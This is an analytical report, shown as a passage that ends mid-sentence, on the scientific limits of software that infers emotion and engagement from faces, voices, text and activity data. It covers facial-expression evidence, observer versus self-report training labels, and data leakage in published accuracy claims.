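The standard vocabulary for the first task is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial movement into numbered action units, which describe movements without assigning them any meaning. For example, action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips.

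Software can code facial movements accurately under good conditions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on posed, well-lit frontal photos. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83 percent. Programs can also mistake a person's looks for movement. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) filmed 158 Korean adults watching video clips and excluded seven because the software gave implausibly high readings. They found cases in which the software had read eyebrow shape or make-up as raised inner brows, which it scored as sadness, and naturally large eyes as fear. An employer who sees only the scores would not notice such errors.

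The second task needs a rule that links movements to emotions. *Facial-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language model that writes out this step. In one sample, the output describes a face that is relaxed except for one raised corner of the mouth, then labels the expression as contempt. Even if the model has measured the mouth perfectly, this inference depends on whether people raise one corner of the mouth when they feel contempt and seldom do so otherwise. Classifiers that go directly from the image to an emotion label make the same kind of assumption, but their output doesn't show it.

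Comparing the software with a human observer does not test whether facial movements reveal feelings. In Choi and colleagues' study, the program's joy scores agreed almost perfectly with a trained rater's (an intraclass correlation of 0.94). But the rater looked at still frames of the same faces, so the agreement shows only that both detected the same smiles. To find out whether the smiling people felt joy, researchers need evidence other than facial expressions.

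### What Barrett and colleagues looked for

Barrett and her four co-authors, who came from different theoretical traditions, reviewed that evidence for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They tested what they call the common view, that each emotion has its own facial configuration, such as a scowl for anger, and that others can tell what a person feels from it. They covered studies of adults, infants, children and people blind from birth. They examined both how people move their faces during emotional episodes and what observers infer from faces.

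They set four criteria. The first is how often the predicted configuration appears when a person has the emotion. They call this "reliability", but this report calls it the co-occurrence rate because "reliability" has a different meaning in psychometrics. The second is specificity, which means the configuration seldom appears without the emotion. The third is that both results hold across studies, situations and cultures. The fourth is validity, which requires independent evidence that the person has the emotion. They borrowed thresholds for the co-occurrence rate from research on how observers label faces, counting 70 percent or more as strong support, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak.

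Adults made the predicted faces more often than chance, but the link between face and emotion was weak in both laboratories and everyday settings. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a "Duchenne" smile, which combines raised lip corners with raised cheeks and which many psychologists had regarded as the sign of genuine happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. The predicted faces appeared much more consistently when researchers asked people to pose an emotion, but posed faces show what people believe an expression looks like, and those beliefs may be stereotypes.

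Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial configurations are not consistent or specific enough to diagnose an emotion. Researchers have measured many times how often the expected configuration accompanies an emotion. For adults' spontaneous expressions, however, the review lists specificity as "unknown", because most studies do not report how often a face appears when the emotion is absent. Smiles that signal submission or friendliness are clear counterexamples, but there is no general estimate. A vendor who claims to detect anger from scowls therefore needs to know how often people scowl when they are not angry, a figure mostly missing from the literature.

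The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that identifies an emotion. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore compare faces with self-reports, observers' judgments or their own assumptions about what a film clip makes people feel. All of these can be wrong, which is a problem for both critics and defenders of the common view. If an angry person reported being calm, a scowl that correctly indicated anger would count as a false alarm.

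### The same numbers, read two ways

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of the six emotions in three meta-analyses. When they counted only complete expressions coded with FACS, the average co-occurrence was 0.13, or about one emotional episode in eight. It rose to 0.23 when they also included partial expressions and expressions coded with other systems. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated 0.30 with the intensity of the predicted expression. The results were strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signals.

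Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in their reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They point out that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and that it exceeds 76 percent of the pooled results from earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left studies of amusement, and studies that followed the same person across several episodes, out of their main analysis of happiness. They argue that including these studies would have made the effects even larger.

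Earlier laboratory work supports the objection about amusement. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reports average correlations between 0.56 and 0.73 between a person's amusement and their smiling or laughter, measured within each person across several jokes, cartoons or moments of a film. In two experiments, an unexpected funny event made 90 percent of participants smile or laugh. The evidence was much weaker for other emotions. Between 0 and 7.6 percent of surprised people showed the full surprise expression, and 4 percent of pupils looked angry when another child cheated them out of a prize. Weak emotions and deliberate suppression did not seem to explain the gap. Including amusement would therefore raise the figure for happiness, but it would not make a scowl a better sign of anger.

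The two sides mainly apply different standards to the same results. A correlation of 0.30, or 9 percent of shared variance, is a substantial effect for a theory about why people have expressions. Correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.40 if the self-reports had a reliability of 0.70 and the facial coding 0.80. But a manager who reads a score can rely only on the uncorrected relationship.

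Recent studies with automated scoring show a similar split between joy and other emotions. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, facial scores were robustly associated with self-reports for joy, but weakly or not at all for sadness. For anxiety, the association differed between men and women. Sad clips produced a median sadness rating of 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9, but the median score for negative expression, on the study's logarithmic scale, was 0.18 during these clips and 0.17 during neutral ones.

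*Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) is closer to the employer's case because it studied people talking on video calls. Speakers reported the most anger, sadness and joy in the conditions designed to produce each emotion, but their facial scores for anger and sadness did not differ between conditions. Joy scores did differ, but they were not significantly lower when speakers were angry than when they were joyful. Software that treated facial joy as a sign of a good mood would have misjudged many of the angry speakers.

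### From a scowl to anger

A co-occurrence rate is the probability of a scowl given anger. The manager needs the probability of anger given a scowl, which Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. This is the positive predictive value of a scowl, the share of scowls that accompany anger, and it depends on two further quantities:

positive predictive value = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

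Here b is the base rate of anger, t is the co-occurrence rate, and f is the false-alarm rate, or how often people scowl when they are not angry. Suppose an employee is angry in 5 percent of moments and scowls in 22 percent of those. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) cites 22 percent as the average co-occurrence rate for six emotions. The base rate and the two false-alarm rates below are illustrative, since nobody has good estimates of them for ordinary working life.

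| In 10,000 moments | Scowls in 5% of other moments | Scowls in 1% of other moments |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, scowling | 110 | 110 |
| Angry, not scowling | 390 | 390 |
| Not angry, scowling | 475 | 95 |
| Share of scowls that accompany anger | 19% | 54% |
| Correlation between scowling and anger | 0.16 | 0.32 |

In the right-hand column the correlation is 0.32, about the size that Witkower and colleagues consider large, and a scowl raises the probability of anger more than tenfold. A manager who responds to each scowl would still be wrong almost half the time and would miss 78 percent of the angry moments. If people also scowl in 5 percent of other moments, because they are concentrating or squinting, four out of five scowls are false alarms. These figures already assume that the software detects scowls perfectly, so a better camera would not change them.

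### How actors portray emotion

Le Mau and colleagues studied expressions that ought to be clear, using 604 photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker coming out of a bar as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Without seeing the photographs, 839 people rated the scenarios for 13 emotions. Three experts coded the faces by hand because the available software systematically miscoded some action units.

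The actors scowled in about 30 percent of the anger scenarios, and about half of their scowls came in scenarios with a different emotional meaning. The study's summary reported moderate consistency and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. Because the study used still photographs of portrayed emotions, it cannot establish how often people scowl when they feel angry. But actors are paid to make emotions easy to recognize, and most of them did not use the predicted expression.

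The figure of one half also depends on how many of the photographed scenarios involved anger. Anger was the most common category, with 128 of the 604 scenarios. If the actors scowled in 30 percent of those and the same number of times in the remaining 476, they scowled in about 8 percent of the remaining scenarios. At those rates, if anger occurred in 5 percent of moments, only about 16 percent of scowls would accompany anger.

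Modern software does not have to rely on textbook expressions, because a trained model can learn any facial pattern that accompanies an emotion. Le Mau and colleagues tried something similar by having an algorithm group the scenarios by their emotional ratings and choosing the grouping that produced the most similar faces within each group. Of the 80 resulting groups, 34 had at least moderately similar faces, but only one of those 34 matched the predicted expression for a single emotion (fear). Ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained just two to four photographs. The actors' faces may have followed patterns specific to particular situations, but a few photographs can also look alike by chance.

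More recent evidence suggests that some learnable patterns exist. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall personal experiences of 22 positive emotions and filmed them alone as they told the stories. The analysis accounted for how common each movement was overall, which addressed the specificity problem that many older studies had not dealt with. Smiling was a distinguishing feature of eight emotions, nine had other characteristic movements, such as a raised chin for determination, and five had none. Nine of the 22 emotions had a pattern that set them apart from all the others.

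These results count against a simple rule that a smile means happiness and its absence means something else. They also show that spontaneous facial expressions can contain more detail than six categories capture. However, participants chose the two to five seconds in which they believed they had expressed each emotion most intensely, and software that monitors a whole meeting has nobody to select those moments for it. A movement that is relatively more common in one emotion can also still occur mostly in others.

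According to *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (2025), software typically classifies 50 to 70 percent of spontaneous expressions correctly, compared with 15 to 65 percent for human observers. Guessing among six equally common emotions would be right about 17 percent of the time. But researchers recorded these clips while trying to elicit emotions, whereas most moments of a working day may contain no strong emotion. "Correct" can also mean matching either the person's own report or an observer's impression, depending on who labeled the clip.

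### Regularities across cultures

People in different parts of the world seem to make similar faces on similar occasions. *I want to pass on this* (Bownds, 2020) quotes a study by Alan Cowen and colleagues, who found 16 patterns of facial movement that accompanied particular contexts, such as weddings, fireworks and sporting competitions. About 70 percent of the variation in how contexts and expressions went together was common to all 12 world regions they examined. This is evidence against the idea that facial expressions are arbitrary local habits. But the study related faces to occasions, not to what people said they felt, and described the faces with English emotion categories. Software given only a cropped face also lacks the context that made the pattern informative.

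The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) likewise found that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear were largely consistent across cultures. Their intensity and frequency varied, and East Asian participants in particular tended to dampen their expressions. An expression can be consistent across cultures even if it seldom accompanies the emotion. For example, people everywhere could scowl in anger but do so only a fifth of the times they are angry.

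The evidence also comes mainly from societies that have a lot of contact with one another. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional episodes in small, remote societies. Studies of how people there interpret faces have given mixed results. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while the common view is that it expresses fear.

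### What context, voice and physiology add

Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, who defend the view that emotions have distinct signals, now accept in *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They also look for signals in the voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body. Adding this information to a facial score could reduce false alarms, but researchers would need to test separately what each source contributes.

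Context strongly affects what observers infer. Le Mau and colleagues showed people the actors' photographs with the scenarios and asked what emotion each face expressed. Ratings of the scenario alone predicted these judgments better than ratings of the face alone (median correlations of 0.84 and 0.66). Anger was the exception, with the face contributing more than the scenario. A system given the information that a deadline has just moved may therefore agree with human observers more often than one given only the employee's facial movements. It is less certain that the system would also infer the employee's feelings more accurately, because the observers in the study were judging portrayals and had no access to anyone's feelings.

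The order of facial movements also provides context. *OpenAHBU* (2026), which presents a toolkit for analyzing facial behavior, describes experiments in which observers matched animated faces to the intended emotion more often when the movements played in their original order than in reverse. It also cites a study in which patients with major depressive disorder smiled less intensely than healthy people while looking at faces and cartoons. Comparing patients with healthy people is an easy known-groups comparison, and it gives an employer little basis for inferring that an employee who smiles less than colleagues is depressed.

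Most of the evidence on the voice that Barrett and colleagues discuss comes from infants. By 14 months, a caregiver's tone of voice has more influence than the caregiver's face on what a child will touch. These experiments show that tone conveys whether something is good or bad, but they do not establish that listeners can identify a specific emotion such as anger or fear.

Physiological signals can reveal a reaction that the face does not. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports an experiment in which many participants felt strong discomfort, by their own account, but had no detectable facial reaction. Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, tracked their discomfort more reliably. But excitement can also make people sweat, and meta-analyses that Barrett and colleagues cite found no pattern of bodily changes that distinguishes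 one emotion from another. The driving paper proposes combining the two measures, using skin conductance to detect arousal and the face to help show whether it is pleasant. Reading pleasantness from the face would be difficult with passengers like those in the experiment, because many of their faces barely moved.

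## Do training labels record what people feel or what observers see?

A model that scores emotion or engagement usually learns from labeled examples. Each label is either a self-report from the person being scored or a judgment by an observer who watches them, hears them or reads what they wrote. Most large collections of emotional speech, text and video have only observer labels, so high accuracy on them shows that a model agrees with observers.

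### How votes become a label

The labels in DAiSEE, a public collection of webcam recordings, come from observers and include no reports from the people filmed. Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) filmed 112 students watching one educational and one recreational video, then cut the recordings into ten-second clips. Ten crowd workers rated each clip for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration, on four levels from very low to very high. The scale had no neutral option because annotators in early trials often chose it when they were unsure.

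The researchers then filtered the votes by comparing each annotator with two teams of psychologists, who had watched 1,157 of the clips and agreed on ratings for them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, and discarded the votes of annotators who scored below 0.5. They pooled the remaining votes with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which alternates between estimating the most likely label for each clip, giving less weight to error-prone annotators, and re-estimating each annotator's error rate from those labels. A model trained on the 9,068 remaining clips learns to reproduce the pooled votes.

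Pooling annotators' labels reduces the errors they make independently but keeps the errors they share. The pooled label therefore approaches how the student appears to a typical observer, which may differ from the student's actual state. If a student listens closely with her head resting on her hand, and nine of ten annotators vote "low engagement", the pooling algorithm will treat the tenth annotator as unreliable.

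The psychologists could not correct such an error, because they were also watching the videos. Gupta and colleagues report that the final labels matched the psychologists' ratings for 70 percent of the clips they checked. Even this figure overstates the agreement, because the researchers had already removed the annotators who disagreed most with the psychologists.

A model can predict observers' votes very well and still reveal little about the state. Suppose its scores correlate 0.90 with the pooled label, and the label correlates 0.50 with what people feel. The correlation between the model's scores and the feeling must then lie in this range:

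r(model, label) × r(label, feeling) ± √[(1 − r(model, label)²) × (1 − r(label, feeling)²)]

With these numbers, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. It would be 0.45 if the model's departures from the label were unrelated to the feeling. Narrowing the range requires asking the people in the recordings what they felt.

### Speakers and their listeners

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observer labels could predict self-reports. They studied two dimensions of emotion, activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). They trained one audio model and two text models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested the models on MuSE, a set of 273 unacted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own activation and valence immediately after each monologue.

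The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient. It resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls when two sets of ratings differ in their average or spread:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + squared difference between the means)

The audio model reached a concordance of 0.48 with observers' ratings of activation in MuSE, but only 0.03 with the speakers' own ratings. For valence, the text models reached 0.62 and 0.64 with observers' ratings and about 0.3 with the speakers' own.

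Better models might not close this gap, because human observers did little better. Observers' ratings, averaged over each monologue, had a concordance with the speakers' own ratings of 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for activation. Differences in average or spread can shrink a concordance but cannot make it negative, so speakers who sounded more excited to observers tended, if anything, to rate themselves as calmer.

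Results were better on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, where the audio model's concordance with self-reports was 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence. But the speakers rated themselves while watching their recordings, so they could see and hear what an observer would. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably why the speakers' self-reports were closer to the observers' ratings.

Valence was much easier to predict when the content mattered personally to the speaker. The researchers had a language model rate each sample's personal significance from 1 to 5 and also predict its valence. On MuSE, the concordance between the model's valence predictions and self-reports was 0.80 for samples rated 5, 0.49 for those rated 4, and near zero for those rated 1 or 2. On IEMOCAP, concordance was 0.70 for samples with the highest rating. People may show their feelings more openly when they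 talk about something important to them.

This finding needs a more direct test, because nobody asked the speakers what mattered to them. Personal stories may also more often be very happy or very sad, and a wider spread of feelings raises concordance even if the model's typical error stays the same. El-Tawil and colleagues report almost no correlation between significance and valence in MuSE (0.01), but that doesn't rule out a wider spread, since very positive and very negative stories would cancel out. If the finding holds, it counts against the burnout score, because most messages about invoices would rate low on significance.

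### Authors and their readers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, made a similar comparison for social media. They asked 123 people in the United States to submit posts they had written in the past year and to select every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people, who varied from post to post, and five language models then labeled each of the 729 posts. Agreement between the writers' own labels and the majority vote of either the other people or the models ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

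The table shows averages across emotions. Precision is the share of an annotator's labels that the author also chose. Recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotator also chose. F1 combines the two into one figure that is high only if both are high.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed from the author on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
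| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The language models did better than people because they found more of the emotions that authors had chosen, but they were no more likely than people to be right when they named an emotion. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Newer ones may find more, but a post may not contain everything its author knew while writing it.

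These results also don't directly measure the gap between what authors feel and what readers perceive. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes the emotion an author experiences, the emotion the author expresses, the emotion a reader perceives in the author, and the emotion the reader feels in response. Most labeled text collections are meant to record the expressed emotion. Li and colleagues also asked authors what their posts expressed, so someone who wrote a cheerful post while miserable could correctly choose "joy". Readers who missed the expressed emotion would have been even less likely to identify the misery.

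### Customers and annotators

A customer-service experiment shows that observers can agree with one another while disagreeing with the person they are describing. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people play customers in written chats with what they were told was a chatbot. A hidden human wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation toward a good, neutral or bad mood. Afterwards, participants labeled the emotions in their first conversation, and three annotators independently labeled the same 838 messages.

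Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators but averaged 0.21 between individual annotators and the participants. Part of this difference may come from how people use labels. The same three annotators labeled every conversation, whereas each participant labeled only one and may have drawn the line between annoyance and anger differently.

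Results for individual emotions suggest that annotators also relied heavily on wording. They agreed almost perfectly about gratitude (0.96), probably because customers write "thank you". Yet in 56 percent of the cases where either the annotator or the participant chose gratitude, only the annotator did. People thank service agents out of politeness, and some of these participants reported relief instead. Relief, fear and admiration mostly appeared only in the participants' own labels. Annotators also sometimes chose "neutral" when participants reported annoyance. A company using such labels to find unhappy customers would most want to avoid this mistake.

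*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) found the same pattern in a vision-language model that described the emotions of people working with a robot. The model's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.86 to those of human observers in one study and 0.69 to the users' own reports in another. Because these were separate studies, some of the difference may come from the participants or the tasks. The users also reported their emotions after the robot had handed them an object, so they may have misremembered their first reaction.

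### What engagement includes

Engagement is harder to label than anger or joy because the word covers several states. *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning* (Khan, Abedi and Colella, 2022) describes three main components. Behavioral engagement means taking part and staying on task, emotional (or affective) engagement includes reactions such as interest and excitement, and cognitive engagement means making an effort to understand the material. A student can show one without another, for example by completing every exercise while bored, or by sitting still and thinking hard about the first one.

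A camera can record much of the behavioral component of engagement, some signs of the emotional component and very little of the cognitive one. A single engagement score also doesn't show which component is low, just as a burnout score of 7 could result from different mixtures of exhaustion and cynicism.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 30 datasets for measuring engagement in online learning and found that very few used a psychometrically validated scale. Some datasets used one overall rating, while others combined ratings of separate components. Annotators rated single frames, short clips or whole sessions, and in one project nobody explained to them what "engagement" meant. A model's accuracy on one of these datasets is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another, even when both have a label named "engagement".

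An earlier project, *The Faces of Engagement*, was unusually clear about what its labels meant. Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues filmed 34 undergraduates playing demanding memory and logic games on a tablet, then muted the video and asked student labelers to rate how engaged each person *appeared* to be. They told the labelers not to guess what anyone was thinking or feeling, because that made the task too open-ended. Labelers gave the lowest rating to anyone who was looking away from the tablet or, in still frames, blinking.

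With these rules, labelers agreed almost perfectly on whether engagement was high or low (a kappa of 0.96), but less well on the four levels (0.56). Ratings of still frames, averaged over ten seconds, correlated 0.85 with ratings of the full clip, so the labelers mostly relied on cues visible in a single image. Head tilt best distinguished the highest level in a model trained on their labels.

Whitehill and colleagues also checked whether apparent engagement was correlated with learning. Among 21 students, the share of frames with the highest engagement rating correlated 0.47 with scores on a test after the training, but 0.57 with scores on a test before it. It had no significant correlation with improvement between the two tests. The labels may have identified students who were already good at the game, and who perhaps looked more absorbed because they could play it well.

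The labelers agreed almost perfectly, but the study leaves the relation between looking engaged and learning uncertain. With 21 students, it was too small to rule out a link, because a correlation had to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant. Few of these volunteers were disengaged for long. High scorers on the first test also had less room to improve. After rescaling the scores to allow for this, the researchers found a correlation of 0.44, but they warned that they had tried many ways of rescaling.

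### Mostly engaged, according to the labels

Another problem with DAiSEE is that its annotators saw very little disengagement. Gupta and colleagues' best model classified clips as "engaged" or "not engaged" with 94.6 percent accuracy, but always answering "engaged" would be correct for 94.3 percent of the dataset, because 8,548 of the 9,068 clips were labeled high or very high in engagement. When the model had to choose among all four levels, its accuracy was 57.9 percent, while always answering "high" would be correct for about 49 percent of the dataset.

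*Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) still trains on DAiSEE because it is public and includes engagement ratings. *CMOSE* (2023) notes that earlier studies questioned the quality of DAiSEE's labels, and presents a dataset with labelers trained by psychologists. *Do I Have Your Attention* (2023) collected expert ratings and also asked the students to rate their own engagement afterwards. Training can make observers more consistent, but comparing their labels with what students experienced requires the students' own ratings.

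General-purpose vision-language models can rate engagement without training on labeled clips. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) describes their appeal as "plug-and-play" observers. But researchers still need labels to test them, and matching observers' ratings shows only that a model can rate engagement as observers do, not that it can detect what students feel.

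### Pretending to pay attention

People can fake signs of engagement. Fuller, Karunaratne and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement*, studied 22 pharmacy and pharmaceutical science students during ordinary classes. About every ten minutes, the students answered six short questions, including whether they had pretended to participate. Trained observers rated the same students as engaged or disengaged, using a list of behaviors such as listening, writing and talking to the instructor.

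In the group with several observers, the observers agreed well (kappas of 0.72 to 0.86). Yet observers' ratings did not correlate with the students' reports. Students said they were pretending to engage for 23 percent of class time, and observers rated them as engaged in 42 of the 46 intervals in which they reported pretending. If the students' reports are right, observers caught only 9 percent of these lapses. The students had little reason to invent lapses that are mildly embarrassing to admit.

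The sample was small, and observers sometimes do better. In other classroom research, observers' ratings averaged over a whole session have correlated moderately with students' reports of their engagement. These averages can show that one student is generally more engaged than another, even if observers miss many of the moments when either student's mind wanders. A system that alerts a teacher to lapses as they happen has to detect those individual moments, which is harder.

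Gaze has the same weakness as nodding or taking notes. Gupta and colleagues reported in 2016 that one commercial product used the direction of a person's eyes as its only measure of engagement, and that another could rate people as attentive when their eyes were closed or they were looking away. Better eye tracking would fix the second product's errors, but it would not show whether a student looking at the screen was following the lecture, or whether one looking at the ceiling was working out the answer.

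Time on a platform is an even less direct measure of a person's state. People stay longer when a lesson absorbs them, but also when they are confused, cannot find the exit button or have left the tab open. They may leave quickly because they are bored or because they found what they needed. Some tutoring software combines timing with accuracy and treats very fast wrong answers to easy questions as a sign of guessing. This helps identify possible low effort on particular questions, which total time does not.

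### Engagement in therapy and at work

In psychotherapy, researchers can compare a score with reports from both the patient and the therapist. Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, had a language model rate the engagement of 155 patients from transcripts of 1,131 sessions. The model answered 120 theory-based questions about engagement, such as how motivated the patient was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then kept the eight questions whose answers correlated best with questionnaires completed by patients and therapists.

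The resulting score correlated 0.41 with patients' reports of their motivation and 0.39 with therapists' ratings of how hard patients worked between sessions. It correlated 0.38 with patients' views of their working relationship with the therapist and 0.41 with therapists' views of it. Those two views correlated 0.42 with each other, so the score matched each of them about as well as they matched each other. That is respectable for a score based on a transcript, which lacks tone of voice and facial expression.

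The researchers chose questions for their correlations with the questionnaires, in effect using the questionnaires as training labels. To avoid inflated results, they chose the questions using data from some patients and tested them on others, and the associations held. But the selection narrowed the construct. Most of the eight remaining questions concern homework, exercises and changes outside the sessions, so a patient who talks openly in every session but never does the homework could get a low score. The reliability of about 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because one model answered several very similar questions about the same text.

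Some attributes can be judged from a therapy transcript with less inference than others. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, used language models to study empathy, the therapeutic relationship and clients' self-disclosure in 1,573 sessions. Self-disclosure consists largely of what the client says, so a careful reader of the transcript can judge it. It is harder to tell from a transcript whether the client felt understood by the therapist, and the client is the obvious person to ask.

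Psychologists commonly define work engagement as vigor, dedication and absorption in the job. An employer's software is more likely to have data on camera use, message counts and hours logged in. These measures can reflect workload, job type and the wish to look busy as much as engagement. An employee who concentrates on one difficult document all afternoon sends few messages and may look inactive. Before treating activity as a measure of engagement, the employer would need to show that it correlates with employees' own reports of engagement among people with the same job and similar workloads.

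### Self-reports can also be wrong

When observers and self-reports disagree, the self-reports may be wrong. Whitehill and colleagues point out that some students think it is cool to say they are disengaged, while others are embarrassed to admit it. Reports given after a session may reflect its beginning and end more than its middle. Asking people during the session relies less on memory but can interrupt the state being measured. People also differ in what they mean by "engaged" and may not notice when their attention drifts.

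In *Do Lessons in Nature Boost Subsequent Classroom Engagement?*, students rated their own engagement, that of the students near them and that of the whole class. They consistently gave themselves high ratings, with so little variation that the researchers dropped the self-ratings from their analysis. The researchers kept the students' ratings of their neighbors and the class, which varied more, so observers' ratings were more informative than self-reports in this study.

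Employees have stronger reasons than students to hide how they feel. If a manager will see the answers, someone who is exhausted may report feeling fine, and a model trained on such answers would learn to predict what employees are willing to admit. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting training labels confidentially. They can also ask about specific recent experiences, such as whether the person reread the same page several times, which takes less judgment than rating their engagement from 1 to 10.

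Self-reports can nevertheless draw on thoughts and feelings that never reach the recording, an advantage that observer training can't supply. Khan and colleagues cite the argument that self-report is therefore the most valid measure of the parts of engagement that depend on how students perceive their experience. Fuller and colleagues found some support for this. In a group of 101, students who agreed that they had "tried a new approach or way of thinking about the content", which would have been hard for an observer to see, did better on two written tasks.

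Self-reports and observers' labels both contain errors, so researchers learn more by collecting both and comparing them with independent evidence. For cognitive engagement, they could test what students remember from particular minutes of a lesson. They could also change engagement directly by giving some students an absorbing task and others a dull one that requires the same posture and gaze. If the students' reports differ between the two groups but observers cannot tell the groups apart, the observers' labels are not capturing engagement.

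### When to ask observers

For some purposes, the observer's impression is what the user wants to know. A person rehearsing a speech may want to know whether they will seem nervous to an audience, and a company may want to check whether its replies sound rude to customers. In these cases the construct is perceived nervousness or perceived rudeness, and the speaker's own view could be misleading. The observers should come from the intended audience. In Li and colleagues' study, readers' age, gender and race made a measurable difference to how well they recognized an author's emotions.

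Trained observers are also the right source of labels for behavior that anyone could verify from a recording, such as whether a student left the room. Whitehill and colleagues argue for observer labels in teaching because teachers already adjust their lessons to how engaged students appear. Software that reproduces this judgment could help an online teacher who cannot watch 200 faces at once, and this is a reasonable use of a score labeled "appears engaged".

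The same score is much less useful to a teacher or manager who can already see everyone. It would add little to their own impression of a student who nods convincingly while thinking of something else, or an employee who looks bored but is listening closely, because the people who labeled the training clips would probably have misjudged them too.

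## Why do reported accuracies shrink when the studies are checked?

Many studies in affective computing, the field that builds machines to recognize emotion, have reported accuracies above 90 percent. To estimate how well a model would do on new data, researchers set aside part of their data as a test set, train the model on the rest and measure how often it predicts the test labels correctly. This estimate is too high if the test set resembles the training data in ways that new data would not. When other researchers have rerun or audited these studies, the accuracies have usually fallen, sometimes to chance level.

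### A hundred papers on one dataset

The most thorough audit concerns emotion recognition from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. The popular public dataset DEAP contains recordings from 32 people who each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated their feelings after each one. Studies typically split the ratings into high and low, then train a model to tell, for example, pleasant from unpleasant feelings. The labels are self-reports, so these studies avoid the problems of observer labels.

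Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, reviewed 101 DEAP papers from 2017 to 2023, favoring the most cited. They looked for four errors and found at least one in 88 papers (about 87 percent) and two or more in 46.

| Error | Papers with the error | Too vague to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting recordings into pieces before dividing them between training and test sets | 58 | 4 |
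| Tuning the model's settings on data that included the test set | 33 | 13 |
| Picking the model or features that did best on the test set | 31 | none reported |
| Selecting or condensing features using the whole dataset | 27 | 8 |

All four are forms of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches a model during training or selection. Only eight papers gave a working link to code or models, and most of those links lacked the material needed to repeat the experiments. The reviewers therefore had to judge most papers from their text alone, and some papers may have used a correct method but described it badly.

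Other DEAP papers may contain leakage that readers could not find. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of leakage and related errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. They also reran studies that claimed complex models predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. Leakage explained the advantage in every case, and none of the errors was visible in the published text. The true share of faulty DEAP papers could therefore be lower or higher than 87 percent.

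### Cutting up a recording

The most common error starts with a shortage of data. Each DEAP participant supplies only 40 trials, which is very little for machine learning. Researchers therefore cut each one-minute trial into shorter pieces, such as 60 one-second pieces, and give every piece the label of its trial. This turns 40 examples into 2,400.

They then make the mistake of shuffling all 2,400 pieces before putting a fifth of them in the test set. For each test piece, about 47 of the other 59 pieces from the same minute end up in the training set. Recordings made close together resemble each other for reasons unrelated to emotion. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) lists slow drifts in the signal, changes in the electrodes' contact with the skin and the background state of the brain. A model can match a test piece to training pieces from the same minute and copy their label without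 learning anything about pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

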